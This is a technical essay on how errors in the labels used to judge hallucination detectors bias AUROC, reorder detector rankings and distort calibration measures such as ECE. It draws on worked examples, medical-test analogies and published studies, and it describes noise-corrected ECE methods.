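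A judge's error rates also vary with the model whose answers it labels. From the counts given earlier for GPT-5-mini with the correctness prompt, PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.76 for Llama-3-8B's answers and 0.63 for Mistral-7B's. If those errors were score-independent, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 on both models' answers would have a measured AUROC of 0.728 for Llama-3-8B and 0.689 for Mistral-7B.

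### The medical version

Medical researchers often assume that a test's sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, show that prevalence enters the measured values as soon as the reference standard makes mistakes. Suppose a researcher picks a threshold and treats every answer above it as hallucinated. The detector then has its own sensitivity and specificity, and its own Youden's index, J_D. If its errors are independent of the judge's within each true class, the formulas of Subtil and colleagues become:

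apparent sensitivity = true sensitivity − (1 − PPV) × J_D

apparent specificity = true specificity − (1 − NPV) × J_D

PPV and NPV still describe the judge. For any useful detector, both apparent values are lower than the true values, unless the judge's PPV or NPV is exactly 1.

Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, the detector catches 70% of hallucinated answers and passes 80% of correct ones, so J_D is 0.50. With the judge from the worked example and a 40% hallucination rate, its apparent sensitivity is 0.60 and its apparent specificity is 0.76. At a 10% rate, apparent sensitivity drops to 0.40, but apparent specificity is 0.79, almost the true value. Adding the two formulas shows that label errors multiply J_D by PPV + NPV − 1, the same factor that shrinks the AUROC. The factor is the same because J_D is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal at that threshold.

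In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated label errors for a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.80. The reference labels were wrong for 2%, 10% or 18% of cases, and prevalence ran from 1% to 99%. All the common measures in the study changed with prevalence, including those researchers choose because they supposedly don't. With 10% of labels wrong and a prevalence of 10%, the apparent specificity was 0.79. The formula of Subtil and colleagues gives an apparent sensitivity of only 0.50 in that case.

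### Two accounts in the hallucination literature

Two papers on hallucination detectors analyse random label errors, and both are easy to misread. In their main text, Santilli and colleagues describe the AUROC under such errors as "noisy but unbiased". An unbiased estimate, in the statistical sense, is right on average, but in the worked example the AUROC would average about 0.718 over many repeated tests rather than 0.80. In the appendix, they split the pairs into the same four kinds and correctly conclude that the result is biased towards 0.5. The description in the main text is right in a looser sense, since they go on to say that random errors do not systematically favour any one detector.

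The appendix also defines TPR and TNR in an unusual way. TPR normally means sensitivity, but Santilli and colleagues define it as the probability that an answer is correct given that the label source passed it. That is NPV in the terms used here, and their TNR is PPV. A reader who put the judge's ordinary sensitivity and specificity into their formula would get 0.725 at every hallucination rate. The correct value is close to that at a 40% rate (0.718) but much lower at 10% (0.616). Santilli and colleagues call their TPR and TNR constant properties of the label source. Both are the same for every detector in a test, which is enough for their argument about rankings, but they change from one test set to another.

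Ielanskyi and colleagues consider an even simpler case, in which every label flips with the same probability p:

observed AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

The derivation assumes that flagged and passed answers are equally likely to have wrong labels, so PPV and NPV both equal 1 − p. That holds when exactly half the answers are hallucinated, and the appendix mentions a "class balance assumption". The formula is also nearly right at a 40% hallucination rate. With p = 0.1 and a true AUROC of 0.80, it gives 0.740, compared with 0.736 from the general formula.

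The balanced formula fails badly when 10% of answers are hallucinated and 10% of labels are flipped. Among 1,000 answers, 90 of the 100 hallucinated ones are still labeled hallucinated, but so are 90 of the 900 correct ones. The labels therefore have a PPV of 0.50 and an NPV of 810/820 = 0.988, and a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.646. The balanced formula gives 0.740, which accounts for less than half of the loss.

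Ielanskyi and colleagues say that random noise biases the AUROC and that a larger test set does not remove the bias. They recommend computing the AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results, and found that using four judges instead of one roughly halved the standard deviation of the estimate. But if every judge's errors are independent of the detector's scores, each AUROC is too close to 0.5, and so is the average.

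### When the ranking of detectors survives

On a single test set with one set of labels, PPV + NPV − 1 is the same for every detector. If PPV + NPV is above 1, a detector with a higher true AUROC also has a higher observed AUROC on average. If the sum equals 1, the answers labeled hallucinated and those labeled correct contain the same proportion of actual hallucinations, so every detector has an observed AUROC of 0.5 on average. If the sum is below 1, the average ranking reverses.

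This condition is easy to meet because the factor has the same sign as J, so the judge only has to flag hallucinated answers more often than correct ones. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, describe the condition as requiring, in a certain sense, that most labels are correct on average. They point out that nearly all the labels in one group can be wrong if those in the other are accurate enough. In the example with a 10% hallucination rate, 60% of the judge's flags are wrong, but PPV + NPV is 1.387, so the ranking does not change.

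In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, even the entailment model that flagged nearly every correct answer meets the condition. Its J is only 0.047, but its PPV + NPV − 1 is about 0.30. If its errors were independent of the detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have an observed AUROC of about 0.59. However, the model passed only 37 of the 900 answers, so the observed AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.045, enough to hide most differences between detectors.

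Random label errors shrink the difference between two detectors' AUROCs by the same factor as each AUROC's distance from 0.5. Suppose the true AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.77. With the judge from the worked example, the gap of 0.030 becomes 0.022 at a 40% hallucination rate and 0.012 at a 10% rate. With 1,000 answers at the 10% rate, each observed AUROC has a standard error of about 0.022, so the worse detector could easily score higher by chance. Detecting the gap as reliably as with perfect labels would take a little over twice as many answers at the 40% rate and roughly four times as many at the 10% rate.

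Santilli and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account when they tested eight detectors against several label sources. The three sources that agreed best with human annotators were a prompted LLM judge, a trained model called AlignScore, and a ROUGE-L rule that marks an answer correct only if it contains every word of the reference in order. The ranking of the detectors was fairly stable across these three sources, but the AUROC values changed. They take this as a sign that the label errors are small and mostly unrelated to the detectors' scores. This is weak evidence on its own, since label sources that share a bias could also agree on the ranking. If the errors do depend on the scores, for example because both depend on answer length, the factor is no longer the same for every detector and the ranking can change.

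Menon and colleagues also give strong evidence that balanced error, and with it AUROC, is essentially the only common measure whose best model stays best under any mixture of random label errors. Such errors can change which model has the best plain accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated. A useless detector that flags nothing classifies 900 answers correctly, while one that catches 85 hallucinations and wrongly flags 90 correct answers classifies 895 correctly. The useless detector agrees with the judge from the worked example on 775 answers and the other detector agrees on 780, so the order reverses even though the judge's errors are independent of both detectors.

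## Label errors that favour some detectors over others

The shrinkage formula works only if, among answers of the same true class, the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. Many label sources break this condition because their errors are score-dependent. For example, ROUGE-L tends to mark long correct answers as hallucinations, and some detectors also give long answers higher scores. When both are wrong about the same answer, the test counts the detector's false alarm as a correct detection.

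Random label errors shrink every detector's AUROC advantage over chance by the same proportion, but errors that depend on the detectors' scores can raise one detector's AUROC and lower another's, so the worse detector can rank above the better one.

### How a useless detector scores well

Most detectors don't use the labels, and the labels are assigned without using the detectors' scores. As Santilli and colleagues point out, any link between the two must therefore come from something in the question or the answer that affects both. Length is the best-documented example. A sequence-probability detector multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and each is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has 0.12, so the detector rates the longer answer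 as far riskier. Length can also affect labels based on ROUGE-L, because extra words lower its F1 score.

Suppose 600 answers are correct and 400 are hallucinated, and half of each group are long, so length is unrelated to correctness. The label source correctly labels every hallucination and every short correct answer, but it wrongly flags 40% of the long correct answers as hallucinated.

| | Long | Short | Total |
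|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, flagged | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Correct, wrongly flagged | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Correct, passed | 180 | 300 | 480 |

A detector that uses only length scores every long answer above every short one and ties answers of the same length. The labels flag 520 answers and pass 480, which gives 520 × 480 = 249,600 pairs of one flagged and one passed answer. In 320 × 300 = 96,000 of these pairs, the flagged answer is long and the passed one is short, so the detector ranks them correctly according to the labels. Another 117,600 pairs are ties, and each counts as half a win. The total is 96,000 + 58,800 = 154,800 wins, so the observed AUROC is 154,800 / 249,600 ≈ 0.62, although the detector's true AUROC is 0.50.

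If the source had wrongly flagged the same number of correct answers at random, length would have kept an AUROC of 0.50. With these labels, length can even have a higher observed AUROC than a real detector. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.65 and scores unrelated to length would have an observed AUROC of 0.615.

### How the ranking reverses

When a label source misses no hallucinations, every answer it passes is truly correct. A flagged answer is either a real hallucination or a correct answer that the source wrongly flagged, so only two kinds of pairs remain:

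observed AUROC = PPV × a + (1 − PPV) × g

Here a is the chance that a hallucinated answer outscores a passed one, and g is the same chance for a wrongly flagged answer. With random errors, a is the true AUROC and g is one half, which gives the earlier shrinkage formula. When errors depend on the score, g moves away from one half, and a drifts from the true AUROC because the passed answers are no longer a representative sample of correct answers. In the length example, a is 0.5625 and g is 0.8125.

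Suppose a source flags all 400 hallucinated answers and 100 of the 600 correct ones, so its PPV is 0.80. Two detectors score the same answers:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answer outscores a passed one (a) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Hallucinated answer outscores a wrongly flagged one | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Wrongly flagged answer outscores a passed one (g) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| True AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75 |
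| Observed AUROC | 0.740 | 0.764 |

B's true AUROC is an average over the 500 passed and 100 wrongly flagged answers, (500 × 0.78 + 100 × 0.60) / 600 = 0.75. B is worse on both groups of correct answers, but its measured AUROC is higher because it gives high scores to the correct answers that the source mislabels. The effect reverses if a detector's scores fall with length and the source wrongly flags long answers, because g then drops below one half and lowers the detector's measured AUROC.

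In their appendix, Santilli and colleagues conclude that the observed AUROC must exceed the true one when a source tends to flag the answers that a detector scores highly. This conclusion is too strong, because label errors also pull AUROC towards 0.5, and a weak link between flags and scores may not offset that. If detector B's values in the first three rows were changed to 0.79, 0.75 and 0.55, its true AUROC would be 0.783 and its observed AUROC 0.742. Random errors would have given an observed AUROC of 0.727, so the link raises the detector's result, but not to its true AUROC.

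Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for label errors that depend on the answer. It counts every pair with one wrong label as a half, which is why it would predict an AUROC of 0.55 instead of 0.62 in the length example.

### Comparing two medical tests

Doctors face the same problem when they compare two new tests with one imperfect reference standard. Suppose 100 patients have an infection and the reference standard is a PCR test on a nasal swab. The swab collects a poor sample from 20 of them, and PCR misses all 20. One new test uses the same swab and misses those 20 patients and 10 others, so its true sensitivity is 70%. The other uses saliva and misses 20% of patients whether or not the swab sample was good, so its true sensitivity is 80%.

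Among the 80 patients whom PCR detected, the swab test finds 70 (88%) and the saliva test finds 64 (80%), so the saliva test scores lower even though it is the better test. The saliva test also detects 16 infections that PCR missed, but the study counts them as false alarms.

The problem takes a different form in screening trials that give every participant both of the tests being compared. Doctors usually perform a biopsy only if at least one result looks suspicious, and they count everyone else as healthy unless symptoms appear later. Suppose 100 women have cancer and two scans each give high scores to 70 of them. Fifty score high on both scans, 20 only on scan A and 20 only on scan B. Doctors order a biopsy after any high score on A, but they set a stricter threshold for B that none of the B-only women reach. If no other cancers cause symptoms, the trial finds 70 cancers. Scan A seems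 to catch all of them and scan B only 50 (71%), although the two scans are equally good.

Statisticians call this paired screening trial bias. A hallucination study would have the same bias if people checked only the answers that one of the competing detectors had flagged and accepted the rest as correct.

### The evidence on length

Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors on answers from four models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) to questions from four datasets. They kept the answers and detector scores fixed and switched between seven label sources. They also included two trivial detectors, which scored each answer by its number of tokens or characters.

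The length detectors did well when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when the labels came from a prompted judge or AlignScore. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and the trained probes also changed a great deal between label sources.

To find out which label sources to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers. ROUGE-L's F1 score favoured short answers, even among those that all four people agreed on. AlignScore separated right answers from wrong ones at every length. All 450 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, so these results may not hold for other models' answers.

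ROUGE-L recall partly avoids the problem because it ignores answer length. But it also marks as correct an answer that lists several wrong guesses alongside the right one, and it agreed less well with the human labels than the judges did.

Janiak and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Progress*, report AUROCs for individual detectors. These are some of their results for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no example answers:

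| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Length ranks first with the ROUGE-L labels but fifth with the judge's, while semantic entropy rises from fifth to first. The two detectors just behind length in the middle column, eRank and EigenScore, measure how spread out the model's internal activations are. On Mistral's answers, their scores correlate with length at 0.80 and 0.89, so much of their apparent success may come from length.

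Random label errors cannot explain the AUROCs in the ROUGE-L column. The judge marked 39.0% of these answers correct, while ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% correct. If the judge's total is about right, 61% of the answers are hallucinated and ROUGE-L labels 92% as hallucinated, so at most 66% of those labels can be right. If the errors were random, even a perfect detector would have an observed AUROC of at most 0.83. Five of the six detectors exceed that limit, and length exceeds it by a tenth.

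Janiak and colleagues describe perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 as a drop of 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the lower figure. Dividing by the ROUGE-based value of 0.852 gives a drop of about 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because a detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, not 0. Perplexity's margin over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

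The 0.852 may also be misleading. None of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's full results is below 0.5, even though several detectors are close to chance, which suggests the researchers chose the direction of each score after seeing the labels. On Mistral's answers, perplexity tends to fall as length rises (a correlation of −0.42), so low perplexity, rather than high perplexity, may have predicted a ROUGE-L flag.

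Janiak and colleagues also lengthened Mistral's answers without changing their content, by repeating sentences. AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. Showing the model five short example answers reduced the problem but did not remove it. Answer length, used as a detector, then had an AUROC of 0.879 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.664 with the judge's labels.

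ROUGE-L does not flatter every detector. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, perplexity scored 0.733 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.789 with the judge's.

The case for trusting the judge rests on 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, which three people labelled. The main text describes a random selection, balanced to include cases where ROUGE-L and the judge conflicted. The appendix describes a deliberate collection of conflicts. The published precision and recall figures imply these counts:

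| Label source | Hallucinated answers caught | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 |
| ROUGE-L | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 |

The judge was right on 173 of the 200 answers and ROUGE-L on 97. When the two conflict, exactly one of them is right, so these totals, which add up to 270, mean that both were right on at least 70 answers and they conflicted on at most 130. The sample is good evidence that the judge is more accurate than ROUGE-L on disputed answers. But because the sample was chosen partly for its conflicts, 100 out of 130 is not an estimate of ROUGE-L's error rate on the whole dataset.

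Janiak and colleagues also conclude that length is a real sign of hallucination, since it still scores 0.634 with the judge's labels. They may be right, but the score could also come from GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagging long correct answers, as GPT-5-mini did under the faithfulness prompt. The paper does not report whether the judge's 24 false flags fell mainly on long answers, which would help settle the question.

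### Choosing labels to suit a method

If the ranking depends on the label source, a researcher can improve a favourite method's position by choosing the labels. To measure by how much, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 methods, including two based on length, reached the top three across their question-answering tests. They did this first with an average over several LLM judges, then with the label source and settings that most helped each method.

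Perplexity ranked in the top three in 12.5% of tests with the averaged judges and 44.4% with the most favourable labels. A method that scores answers only by their least probable token rose from 12.5% to 50%, and answer length rose from 31% to 56%. TokenSAR's share did not rise. Some of the fractions suggest that the two counts did not always cover the same number of tests, so the smaller gains are hard to interpret.

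A researcher could choose labels this way without meaning to, by trying a few ROUGE-L thresholds and keeping the one whose results look most sensible. The experiment does not show that anyone has done it on purpose.

Some metrics used to label answers also score short text in ways that few users would notice. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard code for BLEU, another word-overlap metric, returns zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than four words. The code for ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, returns zero if either has fewer than two. A correct one-word answer therefore always scores zero on both metrics, which helps any detector that treats short answers as risky.

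### Mistakes that people make

Human labelling errors are not random either. People tend to slip on answers that are difficult to check, and detectors may struggle with the same ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with TRIVIA+, whose detectors decide whether an answer is faithful to a source text. They kept the detectors fixed and replaced 15% of the clean test labels in three ways:

- **Dissenting worker.** They picked annotators at random and restored all the labels on which those annotators had disagreed with the final decision.
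- **Dissenting label.** They restored individual disagreeing labels at random, whoever had given them.
- **Random flip.** They reversed labels at random.

Three of the detectors are language models that give a yes-or-no verdict. One uses a plain prompt, one adds three example answers, and one uses a prompt that another tool has rewritten. The table shows how often each agreed with the test labels.

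| Test labels | Plain prompt | With examples | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.718 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.699 |
| Dissenting label | 0.707 | 0.684 | 0.670 |
| Random flip | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.648 |

Real annotators' mistakes lowered the detectors' accuracy much less than random flips did. Chen and colleagues suspect that these mistakes fall on borderline answers, which the detectors often get wrong too, and the figures support this. Changing a label reverses whether a detector is scored as correct, so the net loss in accuracy shows how often the detector was wrong on those answers before the change. For the plain prompt, that error rate was about 42% with the dissenting-worker labels and 36% with the dissenting-label ones, compared with 25% over the whole test set. With random flips, it was 22%, close to the overall rate, as expected by chance.

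The three detectors stayed in the same order because the annotators' mistakes affected them all in much the same way. Score-dependent errors change the order only when those errors help some detectors more than others, which is unlikely here because the three detectors use such similar prompts.

### When the judge and the detector share a model

Chen and colleagues also used a language model to make a set of test labels, 74.9% of which were correct. The model appears to be the plain-prompt detector, since both have the same prompt and accuracy. The detector with three examples agreed with the clean labels on 73.8% of answers but with the model's labels on 93.0%. Its F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, rose from 0.692 with the clean labels to 0.929 with the model's labels.

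If the detector and the label source had made unrelated mistakes within each true class, they would have agreed on about 63% of answers. Their actual agreement was 30 percentage points higher, which measures how much their errors overlap. This is an extreme case, because the two differ by little more than three examples in the prompt.

Some of the overlap may not come from sharing a model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral-7B detector on clean labels, and it agreed with the language model's labels on 68.5% of answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 62%. Answers that are difficult for any model could explain the difference. So could the detector's threshold, which the researchers chose to maximise F1 on the test set.

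The effects of looser connections between judges and detectors are mostly suspected rather than measured. Santilli and colleagues warn that a detector's AUROC could be too high if the detector uses the same language model as the judge. They expect the effect to be limited because good judges make few errors, but they did not measure it. Their judge was Qwen2.5-72B, and the answers that people checked came from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so similarities between models of the same family could affect their results too. They also suggest that vocabulary or writing style might influence both a judge and a detector that prompts the model to state its confidence.

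Replacing a shared component directly tests whether a result depends on it. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) used embeddings to group ten sampled answers to each question by meaning, then measured how often all ten had the same meaning. This happened for 78% of questions with embeddings from the Qwen family and 92% with embeddings from an unrelated family, so the high figure did not depend on using a related model. The check covers only the grouping, not the correctness labels, which came from an LLM judge whose agreement with the dataset's own answers had a kappa of only 0.487.

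Trained probes can pick up label errors more directly, by learning them in training. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on labels from the length example, where the source flags 64% of long answers and 40% of short ones. A probe that learns only length will give long answers a risk of 0.64 and short ones 0.40. On new answers labelled by the same source, it will score 0.62. Keeping the training and test answers separate does not prevent this, because the labels in both sets contain the same kind of errors.

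How much this inflates published results remains unclear. Training on the noisy labels in TRIVIA+ lowered the Mistral detector's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, but the test labels were clean, so the experiment could not show whether a detector scores higher by repeating the labels' mistakes. Santilli and colleagues trained one set of probes on judge labels and another on ROUGE-L recall, but their analysis focuses on length. A direct measurement would test both sets of probes against both kinds of labels and against human labels.

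### Checks for score-dependent errors

A length baseline is easy to compute, because researchers only need to score each answer by its length and calculate the AUROC. A high AUROC may come from label errors, or hallucinated answers may really be longer. Human labels for some of the same answers help distinguish these explanations. In the length example, the baseline's AUROC is 0.62 with the faulty labels and 0.50 with the true ones. Researchers can also compare detectors on answers of similar length, where length can no longer help a detector.

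Checking for other features of the wording requires a broader baseline. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used one that compares the words of the hallucinated and reference answers without using the model's internal states. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a benchmark that includes hallucinations written by ChatGPT on request. A trained probe reached 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The flaw is in how the benchmark was built, because the prompts contained both the right and the wrong answer, so HaluEval's labels could still be perfectly accurate.

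A baseline that sees only the answer's text can also expose label errors. If a small classifier predicts the automatic labels from wording much better than it predicts human labels, the errors in the automatic labels follow patterns in the wording. Researchers need to report such baselines carefully. For HaluBench, whose labels come from an automated judge, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a baseline AUROC of 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another, so it is unclear how much of the best probes' AUROC of 0.91 the wording could explain.

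A second check is to relabel the test set with another source and compare the size of the changes as well as the ranking. If both sources make only random errors, switching between them multiplies every detector's lead over 0.5 by the same number. In Janiak and colleagues' results, moving from the judge to ROUGE-L multiplies semantic entropy's lead by 1.5, length's by 3.2 and perplexity's by 4.2, so at least one source must have made errors that depend on the detectors' scores. A stable ranking is weaker evidence that errors are random. ROUGE-L and an embedding rule, for example, may both penalise long answers, so an LLM judge makes a better second source than another similarity metric.

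The most direct check uses answers that people have labelled by the intended definition. Among the truly correct answers, the researcher computes g, which is how often the detector scores an answer that the label source wrongly flagged higher than one it passed. If the label errors are unrelated to the score, g should be close to one half. The matching figure for the truly hallucinated answers is how often the detector scores an answer that the label source flagged higher than one it wrongly passed. Both figures have to be computed separately for each detector, since the same label errors can favour one detector and not another.

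Small audits make this check imprecise. Janiak and colleagues' sample has 24 correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged and 106 that it passed, so an estimate of g would have a standard error of about 0.066, and a g of 0.60 would be hard to tell from chance. The 900 hand-labelled answers described earlier include 76 correct ones that GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged and 423 that it passed, which lowers the standard error to about 0.036.

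At a PPV of 0.80, raising g by 0.10 adds 0.02 to the observed AUROC if a stays the same. That is small when one detector leads by 0.10, but it could change which detector ranks higher when the gap is 0.01.

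## How label errors distort calibration, and how to correct for them

AUROC depends only on the order of a detector's scores, so label errors that are independent of those scores do not change how detectors rank on average. They can still distort calibration, which compares a detector's stated risk with the share of answers that are actually hallucinated. A judge that flags too many or too few answers changes the measured share, which can make a well-calibrated detector look poorly calibrated or a poorly calibrated one look perfect.

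### How often the judge flags answers at each score

Take all the answers to which a detector gives the same score z, and let m(z) be the share of them that are truly hallucinated. A perfectly calibrated detector has m(z) = z at every score. The judge flags some of these answers rightly, a share of sensitivity × m(z), and some wrongly, a share of (1 − specificity) × (1 − m(z)). Adding the two gives:

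flagged rate at z = (1 − specificity) + J × m(z)

J is again the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1. For the judge from the worked example (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.85), the flagged rate is 0.15 + 0.75 × m(z). A perfectly calibrated detector then produces these figures:

| Stated risk and true rate | Flagged rate | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.125 too low |
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.075 too low |
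| 0.6 | 0.600 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.075 too high |

Against the noisy labels, the detector seems to understate risks below 0.6 and overstate risks above it. If its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its apparent ECE is 0.065, although its true ECE is 0.

Label errors usually distort ECE more when hallucinations are rare, because most scores then lie far below 0.6. If every score is below 0.6, a perfectly calibrated detector has an apparent ECE of 0.15 − 0.25 × the hallucination rate. At a 10% hallucination rate, the apparent ECE is 0.125, which is larger than the detector's average predicted risk of 0.10.

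Real judges can do worse. If GPT-5-mini's errors don't depend on the detector's score, the error counts given earlier imply that a correctly stated risk of 10% would appear as 17% on Llama-3-8B's answers and 28% on Mistral-7B's with the correctness prompt. With the faithfulness prompt, it would appear as 82% on Mistral-7B's answers.

### Recalibrating to the judge's labels

A hypothetical detector A always outputs the true hallucination rate, while detector B outputs 0.15 + 0.75 × the true rate, so B assigns a risk of 0.225 to answers of which only 10% are hallucinated. Both rank the answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. If the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, A has a true ECE of 0 and an apparent ECE of 0.065, while B has a true ECE of 0.065 and an apparent ECE of 0.

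B can result from recalibration, a common procedure that adjusts a finished detector's scores to match observed frequencies. The fixed-bin method sorts answers into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of flagged answers in its bin. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and temperature scaling stretches or compresses all the scores with a single number. If a researcher recalibrates A to the judge's labels with enough narrow bins, A turns into B. Its ECE appears to fall from 0.065 to 0, while its true ECE rises from 0 to 0.065. Testing on fresh answers would not reveal the mistake if the same judge labelled them.

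Training a detector on noisy labels has a similar effect. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that, under a broad class of random label errors, a flexible model trained with a standard loss can stay accurate but lose its calibration, because it learns the frequencies of the noisy labels.

ECE can also hide the damage because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) corrupted the labels used to train and calibrate a classifier. With clean labels, the classifier's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, and ECE was 7.0%. With 10% of labels corrupted at random, confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy, but ECE was still 6.4%. At 40% corruption, ECE reached 24.4%. Each noise level had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but confidence was below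 accuracy at every level of corruption.

### The corrected label

If the judge's error rates are known, the flagged-rate formula can be turned round. Subtract the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) from the flagged rate and divide by J, and the result is the true rate. The same operation works on single labels, with 1 for a flagged answer and 0 for a passed one:

corrected label = (label − false-positive rate) / J

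For the judge in the running example, a flag becomes (1 − 0.15)/0.75 = 1.133 and a pass becomes (0 − 0.15)/0.75 = −0.20. Neither is a valid probability, but the corrected labels average to the true label for both hallucinated and correct answers. The judge flags 90% of hallucinated answers, so their corrected labels average 0.90 × 1.133 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 1. It flags 15% of correct answers, so theirs average 0.15 × 1.133 − 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.

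Suppose 200 answers have a stated risk of 0.10 and the judge flags 45 of them. The corrected labels add up to 45 × 1.133 − 155 × 0.20 = 20, which is 10% of 200, so the apparent gap of 0.125 disappears. But the correction makes the estimate noisier. The standard error of the rate in this group is 0.039 with corrected labels, whereas it would be 0.021 with true labels. Reaching the same precision with corrected labels would take about 3.4 times as many answers.

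### Noise-corrected ECE

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, build an estimate of ECE from these corrected labels. In the terms used here, it has four steps:

1. Estimate each judge's false-positive rate and sensitivity, from a hand-checked sample or from how the judges agree.
2. Turn every label into a corrected label. If there are several judges, average their corrected labels for each answer, giving more weight to judges whose corrected labels are less noisy.
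3. Group the answers by score, and find the gap in each group between the average corrected label and the average stated risk.
4. Average the sizes of the gaps, weighted by group size.

Hanada and Futami prove an upper bound on the error of this estimate. The bound has three terms, and the first comes from grouping the answers. If half the answers have a stated risk of 0.25, half have 0.75, and the true rate is 0.50 for both, the true ECE is 0.25. But putting all the answers in one group gives an estimate of 0 because the gaps cancel. Narrower groups reduce this error.

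The second term is sampling error, which grows with the number of groups, shrinks with the number of answers and gets larger as J gets smaller. Using more, narrower groups therefore increases sampling error, and the best compromise is for the number of groups to grow with the cube root of the number of answers. The guarantee is loose at ordinary sample sizes. For the judge in the running example, with ten groups and 1,000 answers, the sampling term alone is 0.19 at 95% confidence, although typical errors are much smaller.

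The third term comes from errors in the judge's estimated error rates, and adding more test answers does not reduce it. If a researcher estimates the example judge's false-positive rate as 0.10 when it is actually 0.15, a true rate of 0.10 is estimated as (0.225 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.156. The size of this term depends on the judge's true error rates, so the limit cannot be used directly as a confidence interval.

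### How well the correction works

Hanada and Futami first tested the estimate on simulated data, where they knew the true ECE. Three simulated annotators labelled each example, with false-positive rates of 8% to 18% and false-negative rates of 6% to 16%. When the same 8,000 examples were used to estimate these rates and to measure ECE, the estimated ECE was off by about 0.004 on average for two predictors whose true ECEs were 0.090 and 0.083. Splitting the examples between the two tasks made the estimate less accurate.

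For a perfectly calibrated predictor, the average error was larger, at 0.013. Chance gaps in the groups count as positive whichever direction they go, so they add up instead of cancelling, and the estimate is nearly always above zero. In another simulation, a recalibrated predictor had an ECE of 0.010 when measured against the known true rates, but its noise-corrected ECE was 0.022. A small positive noise-corrected ECE is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

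A simple majority vote did nearly as well as the correction in one of the simulated conditions. The vote fails only when at least two of the three annotators are wrong about the same example. With independent errors at these rates, it has a false-positive rate of about 4% and a false-negative rate of about 3%. Voting would not cancel the errors of LLM judges that share a mistaken definition.

The next experiment tested recalibration on four tables of real data about people, including income and loan records. Six kinds of classifier learned from the original labels, and Hanada and Futami then recalibrated them using labels from two to four simulated annotators. They measured ECE against the original labels of separate test examples:

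| Dataset | Before recalibration | Fixed bins, noisy labels | Fixed bins, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.0658 | 0.0917 | 0.0080 |
| CreditDefault | 0.0843 | 0.0906 | 0.0151 |
| HMDA | 0.0644 | 0.1139 | 0.0079 |
| MEPS | 0.1065 | 0.1056 | 0.0239 |

On three of the four datasets, recalibrating the classifier to the noisy labels made its calibration worse. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since the overall average was 82.47% with noisy labels and 82.48% with corrected ones. Correcting the labels did not help every method, and temperature scaling with corrected labels raised the ECE on MEPS to 0.1209. The simulated annotators also made exactly the kind of errors that the correction assumes.

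A harder test used CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that three people each labelled, with real human mistakes. Hanada and Futami reduced the labels to "animal" or "vehicle" and used the image model CLIP to give each photograph a probability of showing an animal. The original CIFAR-10 labels served as the truth:

| | ECE, original labels | ECE, average of the three people | Noise-corrected ECE |
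|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0.0213 | 0.0283 | 0.0244 |
| Recalibrated to the average | 0.0435 | 0.0045 | 0.0470 |
| Recalibrated to corrected labels | 0.0047 | 0.0429 | 0.0048 |

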